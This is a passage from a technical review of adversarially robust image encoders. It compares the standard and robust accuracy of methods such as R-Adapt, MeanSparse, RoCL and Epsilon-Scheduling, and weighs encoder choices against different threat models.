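| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

Each mixture lowers RA by about one point and raises SA by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on ImageNet and almost 8 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, the mixture has the higher expected accuracy unless attackers alter more than 90% of the images.

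The user has to run two networks for every image and still has no single encoder that is both accurate and robust. A vision transformer doesn't need the second network if it learns two versions of its classification token, the vector it uses to predict the class. One version is trained on clean images and the other on attacked ones, and the user blends them at test time.

### Image-text encoders

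A model like CLIP can classify pictures from many datasets without a classifier trained for each one, so making it robust can lower its accuracy on more datasets. If developers adversarially fine-tune it on ImageNet, its accuracy may hold up there but fall on flowers, food or satellite images.

Two well-known methods of this kind are TeCoA, which uses ImageNet labels, and FARE, which doesn't need labels. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares both with its own method, R-Adapt. The table gives average zero-shot accuracies over 16 datasets, with a budget of 4/255. APGD-CE is the first of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

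| Encoder | SA | RA, PGD | RA, APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

TeCoA loses 20 points of standard accuracy and FARE loses nearly 14. FARE is also worse than CLIP at finding the right caption for a picture. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, FARE ranked the correct caption first 78.3% of the time, compared with 86.0% for CLIP.

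Nie and colleagues looked for the source of this loss by replacing CLIP's layers with FARE's one at a time, starting from the input. On Caltech-256, replacing only the first layer, which turns patches into vectors, raised RA from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little. On datasets that FARE had not been trained on, such as Flowers102, replacing the deeper layers lowered both SA and RA. Much of the zero-shot loss may therefore come from overfitting to ImageNet rather than from robustness.

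R-Adapt leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged and imitates what Nie and colleagues saw in FARE's early layers. It blurs the image slightly, which removes fine detail. It then changes the output of the first attention layer to

α · A + β · h

where h is the layer's normal output and A is a fixed set of vectors, the same for every image. In the version without training, A is CLIP's own response to a plain white picture. R-Adapt+ starts from that response and trains A on attacked versions of 2,000 ImageNet images, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

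R-Adapt+ loses only 2.8 points of standard accuracy on average, but the loss varies by dataset. It is less than a point on Caltech-256 and over 9 points on Food101 (from 90.8% to 81.5%) and the satellite images of EuroSAT (from 54.8% to 45.6%).

The robust accuracies are much less certain. Nie and colleagues label the APGD-CE averages "AutoAttack" in their main results, and on these R-Adapt+ leads FARE by 4.4 points. But PGD, usually the weaker attack, lowers R-Adapt+ to 53.5%. If we take the lower figure for each model, the lead is 0.7 points. The version without training scores 48.4% under APGD-CE but 39.2% under PGD, so its RA is well below TeCoA's rather than level with it.

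The supposedly stronger attack did less damage, as with the randomised classifier RUSH, so something probably went wrong with the attack. Even TeCoA's figures look too high. It loses only 1.4 points under APGD-CE, while MIMIR loses 19 points on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same budget. Raising the PGD budget from 1/255 to 4/255 also lowers TeCoA's accuracy by just 0.3 points. The attacks were probably too weak, which would also affect the layer-by-layer results. A stronger test would run the complete AutoAttack, and then an attack designed to get through both the blur and the fixed vectors.

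Even so, the SA results show that R-Adapt preserves more of CLIP's ordinary accuracy than TeCoA or FARE does.

Newer ordinary encoders have raised the SA against which robust models are compared. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that, with a linear head on ImageNet, the image-text encoder SigLIP 2 has an SA of 89.1% and DINOv3, which is pretrained without labels or captions, has 88.4%. The paper also calls DINOv3's features robust, but it means to corruptions such as blur and to unusual kinds of picture, which does not show what the model's RA would be. Its predecessor DINOv2 kept less than 2% of its accuracy under AutoAttack, and ordinary pretraining gives little reason to expect better from DINOv3 or SigLIP 2.

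### Checking a claim of little or no loss

A developer can make the loss of SA look small by choosing a weak baseline. The fair baseline is an ordinary model with the same architecture, training images and length of training. In Bunzel's comparison, one robust CIFAR-10 model with an ℓ2 budget has an SA of 95.51%, 0.17 points above its ordinary counterpart. But this apparent gain could easily come from network size, since the robust model is a WideResNet-70-16 and the counterpart is a much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Bunzel used the smaller network because he found no published score for an ordinary network of the right size.

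ΔCLIP's standard accuracy on ImageNet is only 1.8 points below that of OpenAI's CLIP, but the two models were trained on different datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Some papers don't include an ordinary baseline. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that its method improves both clean and robust accuracy, averaged over three runs, compared with PGD-based adversarial training and MART, another robust training method. This is evidence of a better robust model, but it doesn't show how much SA the model still loses.

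Comparisons of SA also need matching budgets. Croce and colleagues list one WideResNet-70-16 design with an SA of 93.25% when trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 95.54% when trained for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A developer who switched from the first budget to the second could report 2.3 points more SA without improving the method.

#### MeanSparse and adaptive attacks

MeanSparse illustrates why AutoAttack alone may not be enough. It removes small deviations of a trained robust model's features from their average, which barely lowers SA and appears to raise RA. This operation can block the gradient, so the adaptive attack uses Athalye and colleagues' approximation method to get around it. The table gives results for three models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists.

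| Original model | RA before MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raises each model's RA by 1 to 2.1 points. Under the adaptive attack, all three have a lower RA than the original model had without it. The same may have happened on ImageNet, where Bunzel gives the leading MeanSparse model an RA of 62.12% and Croce and colleagues list it at 58.92%.

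ZePAD's claim to robustness without any loss of SA still needs testing with an adaptive attack.

#### RoCL's unusually high standard accuracy

Kim and colleagues' RoCL encoder, fine-tuned adversarially with an added self-supervised loss, reached a standard accuracy of 91.34% with a ResNet-18. With the larger ResNet-50, standard accuracy was only 84.67%, while robust accuracy under PGD was higher, at 52.44% against 49.66% for the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's high standard accuracy is surprising and needs to be replicated.

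The RoCL ResNet-18's SA is unusually high, even by later standards. Bunzel gives an ordinary ResNet-18 an SA of 93.02% on CIFAR-10, so the RoCL model would have lost only 1.7 points. The smallest loss among the 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with an exactly matching baseline is 2.2 points. On RobustBench, the highest SA of any ResNet-18 or close variant with an RA above 2% is 89.02%, and that model used extra training data.

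The 6.7-point drop with the larger network is also unusual. Among the three networks trained on the same 100 million generated images, SA rises slightly with each increase in size.

Fan and colleagues' fine-tuned RoCL model had an SA about ten points lower, but they didn't use the added self-supervised loss, so their experiment was not a replication. A replication would repeat Kim and colleagues' procedure several times on both networks, measure SA and RA on the same final weights, and run AutoAttack as well as PGD. Until then, the 91.34% SA is weak evidence that adversarial fine-tuning can preserve nearly all of an encoder's standard accuracy.

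## Choosing between pretrained encoders

An adversarially pretrained encoder usually has lower standard accuracy (SA) than an ordinary one on its own pretraining data. Most users have different images, on which the gap can grow, vanish or reverse, and robust accuracy (RA) may not carry over to them. Robust pretraining is most useful when the encoder will stay frozen and attacks are a real threat. A user who can run long adversarial fine-tuning often does as well with an ordinary encoder.

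### Transfer to a new dataset

Fan and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-100 and used them to build classifiers for STL-10. The table gives results for a linear head trained on clean images and for adversarial full fine-tuning. RA is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Pretraining | SA, linear probing | RA, linear probing | SA, adversarial full fine-tuning | RA, adversarial full fine-tuning |
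|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.11% | 19.54% | 55.85% | 29.18% |
| RoCL | 47.86% | 12.39% | 57.83% | 27.55% |
| ACL | 45.91% | 21.75% | 57.16% | 28.68% |
| AdvCL | 50.71% | 20.86% | 61.56% | 30.51% |

With a linear head, AdvCL's SA is 4.80 points higher than ACL's, but its RA is 0.89 points lower. (Under PGD, AdvCL's RA is also higher, at 30.35% to 26.32%.) If all mistakes matter equally, AdvCL is the better of the two unless attackers alter more than 84% of the images. After adversarial full fine-tuning, AdvCL has the highest SA and RA of the four.

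The pretraining data can matter more than the method. When Fan and colleagues pretrained AdvCL on CIFAR-10 instead, its standard accuracy on STL-10 with a linear head rose by 13 points to 63.73%, and its robust accuracy rose to 25.74%. Nine of STL-10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of the gain. With CIFAR-10 pretraining, AdvCL beat ACL on both accuracies, though only by half a point on robust accuracy.

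Two encoders with similar scores on their pretraining data can also differ widely on new data. Addepalli and colleagues compared supervised TRADES with their own method, ProFeAT, using a WideResNet-34-10 pretrained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, RA under AutoAttack was 25.72% for TRADES and 26.81% for ProFeAT. With linear heads for STL-10, it was 11.26% for TRADES and 19.46% for ProFeAT, although TRADES had slightly higher SA. After 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning, RA was almost equal again, at 31.01% and 31.23% under GAMA. The large difference therefore matters mainly if the encoder will stay frozen.

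### Robust encoders with higher standard accuracy on new data

Robust pretraining can raise standard accuracy on a new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 12 other classification datasets. For each dataset they chose the best of four architectures and, for the robust networks, the best perturbation budget for training. With a frozen encoder and a linear head, the robust networks had higher standard accuracy on all 12 datasets, by an average of 5.2 points. The gain was 21 points on CIFAR-100 (81.16% against 60.08%), but less than a quarter of a point on textures, flowers and pets. After full fine-tuning on clean images, the average gain was only 0.8 points.

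The robust networks transferred better to CIFAR-10 despite being much less accurate on ImageNet. One architecture had a standard accuracy on ImageNet of 73.66% after ordinary training and 56.78% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust version reached 97.27%, compared with 96.08% for the ordinary one. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately. In support, they found that among networks with the same training budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10.

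These results are weak evidence about resistance to attacks, because Salman and colleagues didn't measure RA on the new tasks. The training budgets that worked best were also small. The best for CIFAR-10 was an ℓ2 budget of 3, which changes each value of a 224 × 224 picture by about 2/255 if the attacker spreads it evenly. The best budget for most of the other datasets was about ten times smaller. An encoder trained against such small changes may have little resistance to an attack at 4/255.

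Image size may also explain part of the large gains on CIFAR. The networks are built for ImageNet-sized pictures, so CIFAR's 32 × 32 pictures have to be enlarged, and the enlarged pictures contain little fine detail. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other datasets' pictures to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, larger perturbation budgets in pretraining worked better there too. A robust encoder probably loses little by being insensitive to fine detail when the pictures contain so little of it.

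A user who cares only about standard accuracy would now do better with a recent ordinary encoder than with the robust networks of 2020. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) reports that DINOv2 with a linear head scores 98% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-100. Salman and colleagues' best robust networks scored 95.50% and 81.16%.

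### Segmentation and depth estimation

Some users want one encoder for several tasks, and robustness in classification may not extend to other tasks. Kowalczuk and colleagues started with DINO, an ordinary vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and used DeACL to make a robust version, also training on ImageNet. They froze both encoders and trained a linear layer for each task.

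Both attacks used 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The feature attack is a backbone attack, which targets the encoder's features and does not use the linear layer. The task attack goes through the linear layer and maximises the error on the task. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets. The other three are for semantic segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every pixel. Their score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class, divided by the total area the two regions cover, and averaged over the classes.

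| Dataset | Clean, DINO | Clean, DeACL | Feature attack, DINO | Feature attack, DeACL | Task attack, DINO | Task attack, DeACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 91% | 1% | 73% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 72% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 98% | 97% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 23% |
| ADE20k | 27% | 24% | 1% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| CityScapes | 45% | 36% | 6% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
| PASCAL VOC | 56% | 51% | 6% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

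DeACL lowers every clean score. It helps a great deal against the feature attack but, except on STL-10, barely helps against the task attack. The pattern is the same for depth estimation, where the model predicts how far away each pixel is. DeACL raises the error on clean images from 0.61 to 0.68. It lowers the error from 1.28 to 0.92 under the feature attack, but only from 1.79 to 1.71 under the task attack.

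Keeping the linear layer secret would force an attacker to use something like the feature attack, unless they know the task. In that case, they could train a similar layer on similar images and run the task attack through it.

Kowalczuk and colleagues point out that STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so the encoder's robustness may hold only for images like those it trained on. The perturbation budget of 8/255 probably contributed too, since it is twice the usual one for ImageNet models. They also tested only one robust encoder, and other kinds of robust pretraining might transfer better.

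Salman and colleagues found that networks that started from the best robust encoder beat those that started from an ordinary one at detecting objects and segmenting individual objects. This is compatible with Kowalczuk and colleagues' less favourable results, because Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the networks, chose the best training budget, and tested only on clean images.

### A comparison of 40 encoders

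The broadest comparison of encoders for adversarial fine-tuning comes from Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. They took 40 pretrained encoders and trained each with two losses, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. They also used three protocols:

- linear probing for 50 epochs
- full fine-tuning for 5 epochs
- full fine-tuning for 50 epochs

All the training, including linear probing, used images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The six datasets were small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each. They covered everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite pictures of land use.

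Heuillet and colleagues then tested each of the 1,440 trained classifiers on five versions of the test images: clean images, images with common corruptions such as blur or snow, and images under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. This gave 7,200 accuracies. They used AutoAttack, but the description suggests that they applied only one of its four attacks to each image, taking the attacks in turn. If so, the accuracies under attack are higher than the full ensemble would give.

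#### Sum scores and Borda scores

For each protocol, 80 combinations of encoder and loss are scored on 30 tests (five versions of each of six datasets). The sum score adds up a combination's 30 accuracies, so the maximum is 30, and dividing by 30 gives the mean accuracy. The Borda score uses only ranks. On each test, a combination gets one point for every rank below its own, so coming first on all 30 tests with no ties would give 30 × 79 = 2,370 points.

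For each protocol, the next table compares the ordinary combination that has the highest Borda score with the highest-scoring robust one.

| Protocol | First by Borda score | Mean accuracy | Best of the other kind | Borda rank | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Robust DeiT-S | 30.4% | Ordinary EfficientNet-B0 | 9 | 3.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Robust ConvNeXt-T | 20.2% | Ordinary DeiT-S | 5 | 13.0% |
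| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 66.0% | Robust ConvNeXt-B | 9 | 55.4% |

Robust encoders take the top eight places in linear probing and the top four after 5 epochs of full fine-tuning. After 50 epochs, the best robust encoder ranks ninth. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pretraining, ranks first when fine-tuned with TRADES. Its Borda score is 2,281, close to the maximum.

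The robust encoders' lead under the two protocols that need less compute is smaller by sum score. They still rank first, but in linear probing the next two are ordinary encoders, with mean accuracies of 27.0% and 26.7%. An ordinary encoder can reach such a mean by doing well on clean and corrupted images, even if it fails under every attack.

The Borda score has a different weakness, in that it can rank inaccurate models highly. EfficientNet-B0 comes ninth out of 80 in linear probing with a mean accuracy of 3.3%. A likely reason is that 18 of the 30 tests involve attacks, and many of its competitors score zero under attack. On a dataset with 100 classes, a classifier that gives almost the same answer to every image is right about 1% of the time, with or without an attack, which is enough to outrank a classifier that scores zero.

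All the encoders do much better with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. The best mean accuracy is then 66.0%, compared with 30.4% for linear probing and 25.8% for 5 epochs of fine-tuning. The paper describes the best sum score after 50 epochs as 61% higher than after 5, but it is 156% higher; the 5-epoch score is 61% lower. A user with enough computation for long fine-tuning gains more from it than from choosing the right encoder for a protocol that needs less computation.

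#### Robust and ordinary versions of the same architecture

Only five of the 40 encoders had robust pretraining, and the best of the other 35 will tend to beat the best of those five even if robust pretraining makes no difference. All five were also pretrained on ImageNet-1k, while the winning ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-22k.

It is fairer to compare robust and ordinary encoders with the same architecture and pretraining dataset. Heuillet and colleagues' rankings include a matching ordinary encoder for each robust one. The table gives mean accuracies with TRADES.

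| Architecture | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | 50 epochs, ordinary | 50 epochs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.3% | 16.6% | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| DeiT-S | 9.9% | 23.2% | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 14.6% | 25.2% | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.7% | 11.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B | 14.5% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 30.9% |

After 50 epochs, robust pretraining does better than ordinary pretraining for three architectures and worse for two. For ConvNeXt-B, it adds 0.7 points, while switching ordinary pretraining from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-22k adds 11.3. The winner's lead may therefore come more from its pretraining data than from the lack of robust pretraining.

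In linear probing, robust pretraining helps the three medium-sized networks but not the two large ones. It isn't clear why. Each combination had the same computing budget for tuning, so the large networks had fewer trials, but this was also true of their ordinary versions. A user who needs a frozen encoder should therefore test several robust ones rather than assume that the largest is best.

Heuillet and colleagues also advise changing the loss between pretraining and long fine-tuning. The five robust encoders were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, and on five of the six datasets, the best classifier built on one of these encoders was fine-tuned with TRADES. The paper reports a p-value of 0.041 for this result, which overstates the evidence. If the two losses were equally good, TRADES would win on at least five of six datasets about 11% of the time.

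### Whether robust pretraining is necessary

Some researchers think a robust classifier must start from a robust encoder. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the TWINS fine-tuning method in 2023, called robust pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness". Hua and colleagues took a similar view after finding that ordinary encoders have almost no RA after adversarial linear probing. But Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues argue in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) that ordinary encoders can work well if the perturbation budget grows gradually during full fine-tuning.

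Adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget can fail badly. An ordinary ViT fine-tuned at a budget of 4/255 on Aircraft, a set of photographs of 100 aircraft types, reached only 6.40% standard accuracy and 2.80% robust accuracy. The failures were less severe on easier datasets such as Caltech-256, where the same encoder reached 68.14% standard accuracy and 41.64% robust accuracy.

Ngnawé and colleagues traced the failures to a delay at the start of training. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. With Swin, another vision transformer, and a fixed budget of 4/255, accuracy began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars, and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Training stopped at epoch 50, so a late start left little time to learn. Longer delays were associated with lower final SA, with a correlation above 90%.

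#### Raising the budget gradually

Their remedy, called Epsilon-Scheduling, sets the budget in epoch t to α(t) times the target, where

α(t) = 0 for t < T₁

α(t) = (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

α(t) = 1 for t ≥ T₂

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the encoder learns the new task on clean images for 12 epochs. The budget then grows by the same amount each epoch. If the target is 4/255, the budget is about 1.9/255 in epoch 24 and reaches 4/255 in epoch 37, where it stays until the end.

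The schedule raised the ViT's SA on Aircraft from 6.40% to 58.60% and its RA from 2.80% to 13.20%. Across six ordinary encoders and five datasets, it raised SA in all 30 cases at 4/255 but lowered RA in nine. At 8/255, where a fixed budget failed more often, the schedule raised SA in every case and RA in 27.

The perturbation budget has to increase gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from clean images to a budget of 4/255 at epoch 12, Swin's SA on Cars ended at 1.90%, compared with 84.70% with the gradual schedule. In some cases, a shorter ramp gave a better balance between SA and RA. Reaching the full budget at epoch 30 instead of 37 lowered SA to 83.00% but raised RA from 43.20% to 47.30%.

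Most of these robust accuracies come from ten steps of APGD with cross-entropy loss, a weaker attack than AutoAttack. But for Swin on Aircraft and Cars, AutoAttack lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains there.

A fixed budget doesn't always cause failure. Heuillet and colleagues used one throughout, and their best ordinary encoder still had a mean accuracy of 66.0%. They trained that encoder with TRADES, while Ngnawé and colleagues used standard adversarial training. TRADES may avoid some of the delay because part of its loss rewards accuracy on clean images from the start.

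#### Ordinary and robust encoders under the same schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned robust encoders, which allows a comparison of three versions of ConvNeXt-B. The ordinary version was pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. The CLIP version was pretrained on two billion image-caption pairs, and the robust version was adversarially pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The target budget is 4/255.

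| Encoder and budget | Aircraft, SA | Aircraft, RA | Caltech-256, SA | Caltech-256, RA | Cars, SA | Cars, RA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 7.60% | 4.50% | 83.27% | 61.54% | 69.60% | 43.20% |
| Ordinary, scheduled | 78.40% | 38.00% | 89.41% | 61.45% | 88.90% | 57.70% |
| CLIP, fixed | 3.10% | 2.50% | 61.76% | 42.13% | 2.80% | 1.60% |
| CLIP, scheduled | 81.70% | 50.70% | 81.19% | 52.68% | 90.90% | 74.10% |
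| Robust, fixed | 78.30% | 62.00% | 85.20% | 67.11% | 86.10% | 68.40% |
| Robust, scheduled | 80.20% | 49.70% | 87.92% | 66.89% | 88.40% | 63.90% |

On Cars, the CLIP encoder with the schedule beats the robust encoder on both standard and adversarial accuracy. This refutes the claim that robust pretraining is indispensable, at least for full fine-tuning. With a fixed budget, the same CLIP encoder has a standard accuracy of only 2.80% on Cars, which helps explain why earlier researchers concluded the opposite.

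Robust pretraining can still help, as the robust encoder has the highest robust accuracy on Aircraft and Caltech-256, by 11.3 and 5.6 points. It also works with a fixed budget on all three datasets, which makes it a safer choice for someone who can't try several schedules. For this encoder, the schedule mostly trades robust accuracy for standard accuracy. On Aircraft, it raises standard accuracy by 1.9 points and lowers robust accuracy by 12.3.

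The schedule doesn't help users who keep the encoder frozen, because it works by changing the encoder's weights. For them, Hua and colleagues' finding that a robust classifier needs a robust encoder still holds.

### Averaging accuracy over budgets

The schedule often raises SA and lowers RA, so judging it requires some way of weighing the two. Ngnawé and colleagues propose expected robustness, the mean accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target ε_g:

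expected robustness = (1/ε_g) · ∫ RA(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_g

where RA(0) is the SA. In practice they measure accuracy at every whole step of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, the mean is

( ½·RA(0) + RA(1/255) + RA(2/255) + RA(3/255) + ½·RA(4/255) ) / 4

The ordinary ViT on Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds, is a case where the answer depends on the criterion.

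| Budget during training | SA | RA at 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56.40% | 19.97% | 36.93% |
| Scheduled | 70.69% | 15.69% | 41.62% |

Based on the published means, the accuracies at the three intermediate budgets add up to about 109.5 points for the fixed budget and 123.3 for the schedule. This gives (28.2 + 109.5 + 10.0)/4 = 36.9 for the fixed budget and (35.3 + 123.3 + 7.8)/4 = 41.6 for the schedule.

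The schedule scores 14.3 points higher than the other model on clean images and 4.3 points lower at the full budget. If the difference changes at a steady rate as the budget grows, the two models are level at about 3/255. The schedule is therefore ahead over roughly three quarters of the range, which is why its mean is higher.

Expected robustness is a suitable criterion when perturbation size varies for reasons outside the attacker's control. For example, a service's attackers may work under different limits, some of which allow only very small changes. If the user doesn't know which sizes are more common, it is reasonable to weight them equally.

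An attacker who can choose the perturbation size has no reason to stop at 2/255, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Against such an attacker, the user should compare encoders by their worst-case accuracy at the full budget. On Dogs, this favours the fixed-budget encoder, by 19.97% to 15.69%.

Expected robustness with equal weight on every budget assumes that practically every image is under some attack. If most images are clean, a weighted sum of SA and RA fits better. When attackers alter 5% of the images and use the full budget, expected accuracy on Dogs is 54.6% for the fixed budget and 67.9% for the schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues describe expected robustness as more realistic because inputs may or may not be altered, and their definition can accommodate mostly clean images because users can choose weights that suit their own threat model.

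### A choice for two users

Suppose two users want to classify photographs like those in Caltech-256 and are choosing among the ordinary, CLIP and robust versions of ConvNeXt-B. The first must keep the encoder frozen and faces an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The second can fully fine-tune the encoder for 50 epochs and expects attackers to alter 2% of the images.

The first user can probably rule out the ordinary and CLIP encoders, since both kinds had almost no RA when Hua and colleagues kept them frozen. Whether the robust encoder is worth its lower SA depends on how many images attackers alter.

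As a hypothetical example, suppose the user's own tests give the ordinary encoder an SA of 90% and an RA of 2%, and the robust encoder an SA of 70% and an RA of 40%. The robust encoder loses 20 points of SA and gains 38 points of RA, so if all mistakes matter equally, it is better when attackers alter more than about 34% of the images. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as one on a clean image, the threshold falls to 5%, which a determined attacker will probably exceed.

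The robust encoder would still misclassify 60% of the images under attack, so the user may need other protection as well. The user should also test robust encoders with other architectures, because in Heuillet and colleagues' linear probing, the robust ConvNeXt-B did worse than the much smaller robust DeiT-S.

The second user can take the SA and RA from Ngnawé and colleagues' results. The scheduled CLIP encoder has lower SA and RA than the scheduled ordinary one, so the user can rule it out. With 2% of images under attack, expected accuracy with the schedule is 88.9% for the ordinary encoder and 87.5% for the robust one. The robust encoder would be the better choice only if attackers altered more than about 21% of the images.

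With so few attacks, the second user should also consider fine-tuning the ordinary encoder on clean images alone. If that gave an SA of 93% and an RA of zero, expected accuracy would be 91.1%, higher than with either adversarially fine-tuned model. Adversarial fine-tuning would be worth the loss in SA only if attackers altered more than about 5.5% of the images, or if mistakes on attacked images were especially harmful.
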